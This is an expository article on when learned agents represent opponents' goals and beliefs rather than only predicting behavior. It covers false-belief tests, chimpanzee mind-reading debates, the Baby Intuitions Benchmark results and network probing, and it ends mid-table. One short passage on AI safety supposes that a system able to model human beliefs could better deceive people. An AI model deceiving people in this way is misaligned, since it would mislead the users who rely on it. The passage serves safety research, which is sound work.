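# When does a learned agent model its opponent's mind? Criteria separating behavior prediction from goal and belief attribution

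## What is the difference between predicting behavior and attributing goals and beliefs?

Opponent modeling is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how one agent can anticipate another. An *agent* is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a poker program, a warehouse robot or a driverless car at a junction. The word "opponent" comes from chess and similar contests. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) notes that many researchers still use "opponent modelling" for the modeling of other agents in general. An *opponent* is therefore any other agent that the system plays against, works with or only watches.

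Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction of that agent's next action, general style ("defensive", "aggressive"), or current goals and plans. This definition covers both a program that only counts how often its opponent plays rock and one that infers what its opponent wants and where it thinks the prize is. Psychologists and philosophers usually distinguish the two, reserving the term *theory of mind* for the capacity to attribute mental states, such as goals and beliefs, to others and use them in prediction or planning. Researchers disagree about whether trained neural networks ever have this capacity and how anyone could tell.

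### Inside a trained agent

Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic loop. The agent keeps an internal state and passes it to its *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent has observed into an action. The agent then acts, receives a new observation, and updates its state.

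An agent's observations often reveal only part of the state of the world, a condition known as *partial observability*. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door could come from many different places. The ideal agent maintains a belief state, a probability distribution over possible states of the world given its history of observations and actions, which Murphy writes as p(w|h). A second agent in the maze also sees only part of the world, so it can be ignorant of things the first agent has seen, or mistaken about them.

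If anticipating an opponent improves an agent's results, training may leave its network with an *opponent representation*, meaning whatever inside the agent carries information about the opponent. Researchers commonly look for one with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the opponent's next move, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the policy uses it, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the representation directly and observe whether the agent's behavior changes. Even then, they may not know what the information is about. Activity that predicts a move to the left could reflect the opponent's habits, goals, or beliefs.

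### Where "theory of mind" comes from

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper on chimpanzees, in which Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do.

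Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man failing to get bananas that hung too high, lay outside his cage or sat behind a box. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They proposed that she attributed to the man both a purpose (he wants the bananas) and knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also offered two other explanations. Sarah might have recognized a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have imagined herself in the man's place and picked what she would do, in which case she attributed a purpose to him but not knowledge. They acknowledged that they could not tell from this first experiment which of the three explanations was right.

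The philosopher Daniel Dennett's commentary on the paper, *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), helped set the course of the field. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) retells his argument. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B looking for food. A may expect B to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without thinking about B's mind. As long as B's beliefs are true, A can predict what B will do from the facts alone. Such predictions fail only when B is wrong, so a stronger test is whether A can predict the behavior of an agent who holds a false belief.

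The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a *false-belief test* for children in 1983. In the version that became standard, Sally leaves her chocolate in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then says where Sally will look for it when she returns. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while younger children tend to get it wrong. Bloom and German doubt that the task is a good measure of theory of mind as a whole, though they accept that passing it is informative.

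### Two boxes

We can put the same situation in numbers. Suppose an observer and an opponent are in a room with two boxes. The opponent wants a red token, which it last saw in the left box. While it was facing away, someone moved the token to the right box, and the observer saw this happen. How likely is the opponent to open the left box first?

One way to predict an opponent's actions is directly from the history, by estimating P(a|h), the probability that the opponent takes action a given the history h. The simplest way to estimate this is to count past actions. In "fictitious play", a method from 1951 that Albrecht and Stone cite as the classical early example, each player models the other's strategy as the frequencies of its past choices. A neural network can learn far subtler patterns, but it still has only a *behavior rule* if it just links observable situations to expected actions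 without representing any mental state in between.

The other way goes through a goal g and a belief b. Here P(a|g,b) is the probability of action a for an opponent that wants g and takes the world to be as b describes. The observer can see neither of them. It infers both from the history and then averages over whatever it remains unsure of:

P(a|h) = Σ P(a|g,b) × P(g,b|h), summed over the possible goals and beliefs.

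(The formula assumes that the history affects the opponent's action only through its goal and its belief.) This kind of inference is common. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) calls Bayesian theory of mind the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about mental states.

Say the observer is certain that the opponent wants the red token. It has a credence of 0.8 that the opponent still believes "left", and it reserves 0.2 for the chance that the opponent glimpsed the move and now believes "right". Opponents also slip: this one goes to the box where it believes the token to be with probability 0.9, and to the other box with probability 0.1. So

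P(left|h) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Now take an observer that has nothing but a log of earlier rounds. In 1,000 of them events took the same visible course: token in the left box, opponent facing away, token moved to the right. The opponent opened the left box in 740. A rule fitted to this log gives 0.74 as well, and it contains no entry for wanting or believing. Nor is the agreement a fluke. If the opponent really does act on its goal and belief in the way described, its long-run frequencies will settle at 0.74, and any rule that fits them well will reproduce the figure. Once the sum over goals and beliefs is complete, all that remains is a function from histories to actions, and a behavior rule is also a function from histories to actions. (Whether this means that no behavior could ever decide between them is a long argument of its own.)

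A cruder observer knows what the opponent wants but ignores what it believes, and uses the token's true location in place of b. Because the token is in the right box, this observer gives "left" a probability of only 0.1, far from 0.74. This illustrates Dennett's point that a false belief reveals when an observer relies on the state of the world. The false belief does not distinguish the fitted rule from the model that includes a goal and a belief. If the token had stayed in the left box in full view, the cruder observer would also have been right, giving "left" a probability of 0.9. Experiments on belief attribution need partial observability because, when everyone always sees everything, beliefs match the world and can be left out of the calculation.

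The two observers that answer 0.74 respond differently to new information. If they learn that the opponent certainly missed the move, the observer with a belief term raises its credence in "left" from 0.8 to 1, and its forecast rises to 0.9. If they learn that the opponent certainly saw the move, its forecast falls to 0.1. P(a|g,b) doesn't change in either case. The observer that uses a log of past rounds has no separate quantity to adjust, so it would need new records for each case. But a richer behavior rule might include a term for which way the opponent's eyes were pointing when the token moved, and it could then shift its forecast in the same way, so this flexibility suggests belief attribution but doesn't prove it.

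### Three grades

That richer rule falls awkwardly between the two descriptions, a problem familiar from research on animals and infants. Zawidzki (2013), in a commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind", complained that most interpreters of the evidence recognized only two options, a full theory of mind or mere generalization from behavior, and called this a false alternative. We can distinguish at least three grades.

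**Behavior rules** are the least demanding. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, describes Jill, who is in running clothes, out of breath and filling a glass at the tap. An onlooker might infer that she is thirsty and wants a drink, and so predict that she will drink. Or the onlooker might predict this directly from her clothes, her red face and the glass. Borg stresses that a "smart" behavior reader, unlike an old-fashioned behaviorist, can form abstract representations, generalize across situations and draw inferences, so long as none of this represents a mental state. Similarly, abstract internal variables in a neural network are little evidence that it represents mental states, because a variable that marks an opponent as "aggressive" may only summarize how it has played.

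**Limited tracking** of what others have seen comes next. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) gives the fullest account of it. Someone with no concept of toxins can still avoid most poisonous food by avoiding whatever smells foul. She tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odor. Butterfill and Apperly propose that an observer can track beliefs in a similar way, by representing what an agent has "encountered" and "registered". An agent encounters an object when the object is roughly within its view. It registers the object at the place where it most recently encountered it, and acts as if the object were still there. In the two-box case, the opponent registers the token at the left box, so an observer that represents this registration expects the opponent to go left without having to represent a belief.

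**Attribution of goals and beliefs as such** requires more than attributing registrations. A registration is only a relation between an agent, an object and a place. A belief is a representation of the world that can have almost any content, combines with other beliefs and with desires, and gives the agent a reason to act. Suppose somebody lies to the opponent, saying that there is a second red token in a third box. The opponent can believe the lie and go and look, but it can't register the token, because the token doesn't exist.

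The formula P(a|g,b) does not distinguish these last two grades, since b could stand for a registration or a belief. Whether limited tracking counts as "theory of mind" depends partly on the definition. Butterfill and Apperly note that it does not count if theory of mind requires representing other agents' representations. A looser definition, also influential, includes limited tracking because it requires only ascribing states that stand between what happens to an agent and what it does, and that play some of the roles of mental states. The looser definition is practical for work on neural networks because researchers can search a network for an intermediate variable of that sort.

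Goals and beliefs also need separate treatment. *Goal attribution* means representing what an opponent is trying to bring about, as distinct from the actions it takes. *Belief attribution* means representing how the opponent takes the world to be, as distinct from how the world is. Goals may well be easier to attribute. Butterfill and Apperly treat a goal as the outcome that some movements serve to bring about, and an observer can represent an outcome without any notion of intention. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work with chimpanzees and found solid evidence that they understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. But Krupenye and colleagues later reported that great apes pass a false-belief test that measures anticipatory looking, as Bugnyar recounts in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (2017).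 The apes might still have passed by limited tracking, since Butterfill and Apperly had already shown how registration could account for a comparable looking-time result in infants.

### Having a goal and representing someone else's

An agent can have a goal without representing anyone else's. In Murphy's scheme, the policy π(a|s,g) takes the state of the world s and the agent's own goal g as inputs, so it could run in a world with no other agents.

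Researchers can easily miss this distinction when they look inside a network. Suppose the observer in the two-box room also wants the red token. Its network will represent the red token as a target, so a probe for the opponent's goal will score perfectly as long as both agents want the same thing, even if the network represents nothing about the opponent's goal. Only rounds in which the agents want different things can show whether it does.

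The same machinery might serve both purposes. Cuzzolin proposes, as a principle, that a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking process to simulate it. An observer could do this by running its own policy with the opponent's goal substituted. This counts as attribution only if the observer keeps track of whose goal is whose. Premack and Woodruff met a version of this problem with Sarah. They filmed the banana problems again with two different men and offered her pictures of good and bad outcomes. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favorite trainer, and two times out of eight for a man she showed no affection for. So she was not just choosing what she would do. But as the two researchers acknowledged, her choices may have expressed what she wanted to happen to each man, which would be her own preference rather than a goal she attributed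 to him.

### Why the line matters

Some proposals for safe AI depend on keeping models of minds out of the system. For example, a *domain-restricted system* is trained on a single bounded subject to limit what it learns about people and itself, in the hope that a system unable to represent what people believe would be less able to deceive them. Cuzzolin argues instead that a theory of mind would help with alignment and safety because it lets a machine explain why people act as they do. Both positions assume there is a way to tell whether a system has such a model, but by Cuzzolin's account the field had no formal definition of a machine theory of mind to test against until he proposed one.

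Anyone who claims that a system has no human model also has to specify what it lacks. In the broad sense, a *human model* is any part of an AI system that captures how people think, judge or behave, so even a rule about people's behavior counts as one. The developer of a system that answers 0.74 from a log of past rounds could truthfully say that it represents no beliefs. But in rounds of that kind, the system would predict what a mistaken person does just as well as a system that represents beliefs.

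## Can behavior alone ever show that an agent represents a mind?

In the two-box room, an observer with a log of past rounds and an observer that reasoned about a goal and a belief both gave 0.74. Researchers who study animals have long argued over whether any behavioral experiment could tell two such observers apart. They usually call theory of mind *mind-reading* and call relying on behavior rules alone *behavior reading*. Whiten (1996) pointed out in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* that an animal can see only what others do and what surrounds them, so mind-reading must itself be a special way of analyzing behavior.

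That is enough to produce what philosophers call the *logical problem*. Suppose a chimpanzee predicts a rival's next move by working out what the rival can see. *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (Halina, 2015) breaks this prediction into two links. The chimpanzee must know that a certain observable situation (the rival's eyes are open and nothing blocks its view of a banana) puts the rival in a certain mental state (it sees the banana), and that this mental state leads to a certain action (it goes for the banana). But a chimpanzee that knows both links also knows that the situation leads to the action. Another chimpanzee that knows only this direct link will make the same prediction and behave the same way.

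The philosopher Robert Lurz turned the point into a procedure, which Buckner describes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. The procedure starts with any hypothesis on which an animal attributes a mental state, and identifies the cues from which the animal would have to infer that state. It then removes the state, so that the animal predicts behavior directly from the cues. Lurz calls the result a "complementary behavior-reading hypothesis". If it is plausible and predicts the same actions as the original, the animal's success doesn't favor mind-reading.

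### Chimpanzees competing for food

The standard case is a series of experiments that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000 and 2001. A dominant chimpanzee almost always gets any food that both it and a subordinate can reach. The experimenters placed a dominant and a subordinate on opposite sides of an enclosure and let them compete for food. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate preferred that piece.

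Later versions varied what the dominant chimpanzee had seen beforehand. As Heyes (2014) describes in *Animal mindreading*, a person hid food behind one of two barriers while the dominant's door was either open or closed. Subordinates were more likely to get the food if the door had been closed. They also did better when the dominant had watched the person hide the food but not move it afterward, and when a different dominant that had seen nothing took its place before the contest. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees have some understanding of what others see and know.

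Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, responded with an explanation based on behavior alone for each version of the experiment. In the simplest, the subordinate avoids food that the dominant has turned toward. If the food was moved, the subordinate considers whether the dominant was present and facing the food when it reached its current place. If the dominants changed places, the subordinate reasons that Joe, the dominant who was there, will probably go for the food and that Mary, who wasn't, probably won't. The chimpanzees in this account are smart behavior readers in Borg's sense, with abstract categories such as "threat display". Povinelli and Vonk denied only that the experiments showed that chimpanzees also use these categories to infer what the other animal experiences. They also thought that more controls would not help, because chimpanzees have had ample chance to learn,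 or to evolve a sensitivity to, what usually follows when another animal faces some food.

The experiments also have more ordinary weaknesses. Povinelli's group had difficulty repeating them, and Heyes notes that a dominant animal that knows where the food is will probably reach it faster, so the subordinates may have been reacting to what the dominant did during the contest. *Vicarious representation*, a later review, counts the basic finding as successfully replicated with sufficient controls, but even better controls of this kind would not distinguish between the twins.

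Andrews shows in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the argument also applies to children, which its proponents may not want. A child who passes the false-belief test could be applying the rule that people look for things where they left them. If the possibility of such a rule discredits the chimpanzee's success, it also discredits the child's. Andrews concludes that researchers should hold both to the same standard and weigh the whole body of evidence, since no single experiment will be decisive for either.

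### Which hypothesis is simpler?

Both sides appeal to parsimony. Povinelli and Vonk argue that a mind-reader needs concepts of mental states in addition to all the behavior reader's categories, so positing mental states makes the explanation longer. Tomasello and Call argue that the single idea of seeing replaces a list of rules about eyes, backs and barriers.

The philosopher Elliott Sober tried to turn this disagreement into a prediction. He drew on two experiments in which chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor. In one they preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and in the other they preferred a silent trapdoor to a noisy one. As *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) explains, Sober proposed giving the same chimpanzees both tasks close together. Suppose 80% choose the opaque tunnel and 70% the silent trapdoor. If one rule about sight and another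 about sound drive these choices, the choices should be independent given what the animals see and hear, and about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) should choose both. If a single thought such as "he'll notice me" drives both choices, the share should be higher.

Andrews replies that a behavior reader could have a unifying thought too. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. In the same mindless sense, a chimpanzee could sort its past thefts by whether the others *detected* it, and remember that things went well when it hid behind a rock or held back a food call. It would then tend to pass both of Sober's tasks or fail both. (So might a chimpanzee that was just more alert than the rest.)

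Statistical criteria for choosing between models weigh how well a model fits the data against how many adjustable parameters it has. Andrews argues that they don't help here, because both kinds of chimpanzee would learn the same number of regularities from the same experience. In *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck finds that these criteria show the advantages of a model with an intermediate variable but don't provide a method of testing whether an animal has one. Buckner notes that "parsimony" covers several things, including the number of free parameters, the presence of hidden variables and the difficulty of the task for the animal. A hypothesis can be simpler in one of these respects and more complicated in another, so simplicity can't decide between hypotheses until someone chooses which respects to count.

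### A state in the middle

Andrew Whiten proposes that a mind-reader has an *intervening variable*, an internal state that links many cues to many responses. Suppose four cues can show that a rival knows where some food is, such as the rival hiding it or watching someone else hide it, and five responses make sense when the rival knows. An animal that learns every connection separately needs 4 × 5 = 20 links. An animal that first concludes "he knows" needs one link from each cue to that state and one from the state to each response, which makes 4 + 5 = 9. Adding a fifth cue takes five more links for the first animal and only one for the second.

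This can be tested, because an animal that has the middle state and connects a new cue to it should show all five responses without further training. Heyes doubts that such a test would settle much. She imagines a chimpanzee, Arthur, who has learned to hold back from a spot if a dominant hid food there or watched someone else hide it. Now Arthur sees the dominant watching a third chimpanzee glance repeatedly at the spot, and he holds back again. He may have inferred that the dominant knows about the food, but the glancing scene may also just look like the hiding scenes. Or Arthur may have seen glancing and hiding together before, so that one now reminds him of the other, a kind of indirect learning found in rats. In either of the last two cases, separate links plus ordinary learning would produce the transfer.

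Even if an animal certainly had an intermediate state, that state could be about something other than minds. The count is still nine whether the state means "he knows", "he detected it" or "he has had a direct line of gaze to it". Lurz favors direct line of gaze as the behavior reader's concept because it would cover closed eyes, turned backs and opaque barriers.

In 2007, Penn and Povinelli demanded that researchers first rule out the hypothesis that animals get by without any special variable for others' mental states. But they conceded that an animal has such a variable if it groups together different-looking situations that arise from the same cognitive state in someone else. Halina argues that chimpanzees already meet this standard. Experimenters have varied the cues widely, using closed eyes, turned heads, barriers, and tunnels that nobody was looking through yet. She applies John Stuart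 Mill's "method of agreement", which holds that if many situations lead to the same response and have only one thing in common, that thing is probably what matters. In her view, these situations share only what the other individual can or can't see.

Lurz would say that they also share a line of gaze, or the lack of one. The lecture notes *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* raise a separate objection, that an animal might track mental states in many kinds of circumstances without representing them. This is the limited tracking that Butterfill and Apperly describe. Evidence of an intermediate state therefore counts strongly against a list of separate rules, but whether it shows theory of mind still depends on how that term is defined.

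### Buckets, goggles and blindfolds

A more promising experiment would use a cue that the subject has never seen affect anybody else. Heyes proposed one in 1998, now known as the goggles test, which Povinelli and Vonk adapted. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets and learns that she can see with the blue one over her head but not with the red one. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time and can beg for food from one of them. The colors are arbitrary, and she has never watched anyone behave with a bucket on, so she can't rely on past observations of other people's behavior. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that she represents that person as seeing her.

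Psychologists have run versions of this test with infants, and *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* summarizes one by Meltzoff and Brooks. Twelve-month-olds normally follow an adult's gaze even when the adult is blindfolded. Meltzoff and Brooks let one group of infants wear an opaque blindfold, let another wear a blindfold with a window in it, and gave a third no experience with blindfolds. When a blindfolded adult then turned toward an object, most infants who had worn the opaque blindfold did not turn to look, while the other two groups did.

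*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes a study in which Senju and colleagues extended the test to false beliefs with 18-month-olds. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore a trick blindfold that looked the same but was transparent. All of them then watched a puppet hide an object in a box. An actor put on the same kind of blindfold, and the puppet took the object away. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected the actor to act as if the object were still in the box.

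That study took its test stage from an earlier experiment that measured where two-year-olds look in anticipation. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to replicate the earlier experiment, first with 48 children and then with 78. These failures weaken the measure behind the blindfold result but don't refute the result itself. A blindfold experiment with adults also found no sign that another person's belief biased the participants' own responses. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* suggests that earlier signs of such a bias may have come from shifts of attention, or that recalling one's own experience and transferring it to someone else may be too demanding to happen spontaneously.

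The evidence from apes is thinner. Heyes reports a pilot study by Vonk and Povinelli that found no mind-reading, but it tested only two or three chimpanzees, with 16 to 24 trials each. In 2015, Karg and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees could use their own experience to infer what a competitor sees, and Andrews counts their result as a pass. She also counts the ravens in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) as passing. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports that dogs failed a similar test.

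Passing the goggles test is impressive, but ten years before chimpanzees did it, Andrews had described how they could pass without representing minds. A chimpanzee who can't do things inside the red bucket might expect that a person inside one can't do things either, including handing over food. Generalizing from oneself to others doesn't require any notion of a mental state. An animal that ate a berry alone and fell ill could predict that the same berry will make others ill.

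Vonk objected that wearing a bucket doesn't restrict a chimpanzee's movements, so she needn't learn that she can't do things while wearing it. Andrews answered that the chimpanzee would then have no reason to avoid begging from someone wearing the bucket, even if she had a concept of seeing. Penn and Povinelli replied that to stop begging, the chimpanzee must grasp a general condition, being unable to see what is going on, not just a physical effect such as bumping into things. But Andrews thinks this condition could be about access to information and need not be about the mind.

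Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, describes another way to pass a test without attributing mental states to others. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal. Someone who sees it might predict from how the lines look to her that a newcomer will call them unequal, without thinking about how they look to him. Similarly, an animal could notice its own experience of a barrier and connect it directly with what others do.

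Lurz proposed an experiment that uses an illusion to separate mind reading from behavior reading. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that dominants take real yellow bananas and ignore fake orange ones. It also learns, from toys, that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. The dominant then looks at a yellow banana through the barrier. A subordinate that reads minds should reach for the banana, because the dominant will think it is fake. A subordinate that reads behavior and relies on line of gaze should hold back, because dominants take yellow bananas in their line of gaze.

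Buckner found a twin for this too. The subordinate might class "yellow thing behind a red barrier" with "orange thing in the open" because both seem to offer the same opportunities for action. It would then expect the dominant to treat them alike, without considering how anything looks. Lurz aimed to separate one particular mind-reading hypothesis from one particular twin. He never claimed to exclude every possible rule, as Colin Allen noted in a review for American Scientist (2012).

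### Is the dispute well posed?

Every design allows for a behavior-reading twin, which suggests that the problem may not lie in the designs. Halina compares it to the "theoretician's dilemma", which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1958. If a theory's unobservable entities successfully connect some observations to others, a law that links the observations directly can replace them. By that reasoning, physicists could drop every particle they can't observe, but they keep them. A mind-reader's success guarantees that a twin exists, so no single behavioral experiment can reject the twin. Halina therefore refuses to treat the twin as a null hypothesis that researchers must reject first. Skeptics who want it to compete should say in advance which rules a chimpanzee has and what the animal will do in untested situations.

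Buckner traces the dispute over whether chimpanzees represent seeing to a disagreement about what representation is. Someone who recognizes cows by their look, mooing and smell could be fooled by a horse in a good cow costume. Few people would conclude that this person has only a concept of cowish looks and smells, and no concept of a cow. Skeptics who say that chimpanzees represent a line of gaze and not seeing need a theory of representation that treats the two cases differently, and they have not supplied one.

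His own suggestion is to look at how a representation changes through learning. Suppose an animal keeps revising the cues it uses, learning to rely on sounds or lighting as well as eyes, and to ignore the eyes of an animal that turns out to be blind. If these revisions make it track what others actually see more and more closely, then it represents seeing, even if its tracking never becomes perfect. This gives researchers something to measure, but a skeptic could still reject the definition.

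Heyes thinks the dispute is between the wrong alternatives. "Behavior reading" covers any rule a critic can imagine, with or without evidence that animals use it, while researchers overlook simpler processes that psychologists have already demonstrated. In one experiment, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room more slowly when a human figure in the room could see fewer dots than they could. This looked like automatic mind-reading, but Heyes and colleagues found an equally strong effect when they replaced the figure with an arrow, which directs attention but can't see. She recommends more controls of this kind, using inanimate objects and species unlikely to read minds. She defends the goggles test on similar grounds. Critics can imagine an animal that understands transparency without understanding sight, but she sees no reason to reject the test on that basis until someone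 produces evidence that animals have such a concept.

### What a neural network changes

Labash and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a neural network to play the subordinate in the food competition. According to *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018), the network learned to go to the food when the dominant wasn't observing it and to stay away when the dominant was. The researchers took this as evidence of basic perspective-taking skills. An obvious alternative explanation is that reward taught the network to link the direction the dominant faces with poor results.

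But researchers can control a network's whole experience. They can make sure that it never meets another agent in red goggles before the test, whereas nobody knows everything that a chimpanzee has watched or what evolution prepared it for. They can also train a second copy with an arrow or a moving block in place of the dominant, which is the kind of control that Heyes wanted. (A language model trained on much of the internet is a harder case, because it has read countless descriptions of people in blindfolds.)

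Researchers can also tell apart networks that behave identically by intervening on their internal workings. Suppose two networks give the same five responses to the same four cues, but one uses 20 separate links between cues and responses, while the other routes every cue through a single intermediate state. Switching off that state disrupts every response to every cue, while cutting one of the 20 links affects only one response to one cue. Experiments that edit real networks use the same principle.

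Buckner's criterion also becomes practical with a trained network, because researchers could create a world that is only a thought experiment for chimpanzees. They could move the network into a world where opponents are blind and find food by touch, let it keep learning, and watch whether the state that used to respond to eyes begins to respond to hands.

None of this shows whether the intermediate state stands for "sees", "detects" or "has a line of gaze to". Butterfill (2022), in *The Myth of Mindreading*, observes that saying what a mind-reader represents means specifying both which model of the world characterizes the process and what links the model to the process. He explains a model as the way the world would have to be for the tracking to make no mistakes. For a state that follows line of gaze, this is a world where everyone notices whatever lies in front of their open eyes. A researcher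 can narrow down a network's model by finding where its predictions go wrong, but she still has to decide whether a network with that model attributes a mental state. It might do so by Penn and Povinelli's (2007) standard but not by a stricter definition, so two laboratories could report opposite findings about the same network.

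## Does a separate code for the opponent's goal show goal attribution?

Goals are easier to test for than beliefs, because an experimenter can vary an agent's goal and its movements independently. This suggests that if part of a trained network's opponent representation encodes the opponent's goal, that part should stay the same when the opponent takes a different path, or is about to make a different move, toward the same goal. It should change when the opponent pursues a different goal, even if the movement looks the same. A part that meets both conditions is a separate code for the goal.

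In the two-box room, an opponent that wants the red token goes left when the token is in the left box and right when it is in the right box. A separate code for the opponent's goal has the same value in both rounds. If the opponent wants a blue token that is in the left box, it also goes left, but the code should have a different value.

### Swapping the objects

*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment that Amanda Woodward based on this idea in 1998. Infants of nine months and younger watched a hand repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two objects until their interest dropped. Woodward then swapped the objects' positions. The hand either reached to the new place for the same object, or repeated its old movement and grasped the other object. Infants looked longer when it grasped the other object. An infant who had learned only the direction of the reach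 should have found that event more familiar.

*Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* calls this the "Woodward effect" and gives the standard interpretation that infants encode the goal of the action. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* notes that when a hand grasps an object with no rival beside it, infants typically form no expectation about which object it will choose later. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that infants just associated the hand with the ball, because that association should form at least as easily when the ball is the only object there.

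Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, show that an observer could behave like Woodward's infants without any notion of intention. For each agent and each pair of outcomes, the observer could keep a running probability that the agent will act toward one outcome rather than the other. Each choice of the ball over the teddy bear raises this probability. Once it is high enough, a reach for the bear violates the observer's expectation. This observer does represent outcomes, which takes more than recording movements.

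The result is also limited by its use of looking times, which measure a reaction to something that has already happened. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that looking times can disagree with where infants look in anticipation. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the infants noticed the change of object than that they had predicted the reach.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

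*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned Woodward's design into a test for machines. In its animations, simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. In the Preference task, one shape, the agent, travels eight times to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places. In one test video, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the other, it goes to the usual place and reaches the other object. A network predicts each step of both videos and passes if its largest error is greater for the second video, so guessing would score 50%.

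Gandhi and colleagues based their networks on ToMnet, a 2018 design for predicting agents from their past behavior. The networks first trained on tens of thousands of simpler episodes, including some in which an agent kept choosing the same one of two objects right beside it. None of the networks passed the test. Two scored about 48% and tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The third scored 26.3%, which is so far below chance that it must have learned something about the agent's choices, but it expected the agent to return to the same place instead of the same object.

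Three later papers ran the same test on other systems. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) used a video transformer, a network that relates the frames of a video to one another. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) used a network that represents each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) used a hand-written probabilistic model. The table includes two more of the benchmark's tasks. Multi-Agent tests whether a system ties a preference to the agent that showed it, so that its surprise is lower when a newcomer picks the other object. Efficient Path tests whether it predicts that agents will take the short way around obstacles.

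| System | Preference | Multi-Agent | Efficient Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, feedforward network | 26.3 | 48.7 | 94.0 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, recurrent network predicting actions | 48.3 | 48.2 | 92.8 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, recurrent network predicting video | 47.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Hein and Diepold, video transformer | 80.8 | 49.2 | 97.5 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues, graph network | 48.5 | 74.9 | 98.1 |
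| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Bayesian model | 99.7 | 99.2 | 94.9 |

Every system predicts efficient paths well, including those that cannot identify which object the agent prefers. Predicting movement well is therefore poor evidence that a system has a separate code for the agent's goal.

The video transformer's 80.8% is the best Preference score for a trained network in the table, but Hein and Diepold found that their model tends to exploit peculiarities of the training data. The graph network scores at chance on identifying an agent's preference, yet it seems to distinguish one agent's preference from another's. It may just have learned to make less confident predictions about new agents. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave it only the relations between neighboring objects, it scored 98.2% on Multi-Agent and was still at chance on Preference.

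Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model succeeds because its designers gave it variables for an agent's preferences, current goal and efficiency. Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare their network with this model, partly because it learned to score surprise from synthetic data similar to the test. The model is more useful as a *positive control*, a system known to have the property being tested. Its near-perfect score shows that the benchmark can detect a goal variable when there is one.

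The infants' results are also weaker than one might expect from the benchmark's name. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-olds a selection of the videos. The infants looked longer when the agent switched objects, first in a group of 24 and then in a preregistered experiment with 48, where the effect was only just significant (p = 0.049). They showed no clear effect on the Multi-Agent task. The trained networks in the table are all small and learned from the benchmark's own videos, so their failures are little evidence of what larger models can or can't do.

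### Reading a goal from inside a network

A network could pass the swap test with a rule such as "this shape goes to the pentagon", so researchers also examine its activations, usually by training a probe to predict the opponent's goal from them. But the probe can be highly accurate for several reasons even if the network has no code for the goal.

The most common confound is that goals correlate with actions. Suppose the opponent sees everything, wants red in half the rounds and blue in the other half, and always opens the box that holds the token it wants. In 90% of rounds, the red token is on the left and the blue one is on the right. Even if a network represents only the opponent's next move, a probe could decode the goal correctly 90% of the time by treating "left" as "wants red" and "right" as "wants blue".

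To separate the two, a researcher can cross the goal with the next move:

| | Next move is left | Next move is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants red** | red on left, blue on right | blue on left, red on right |
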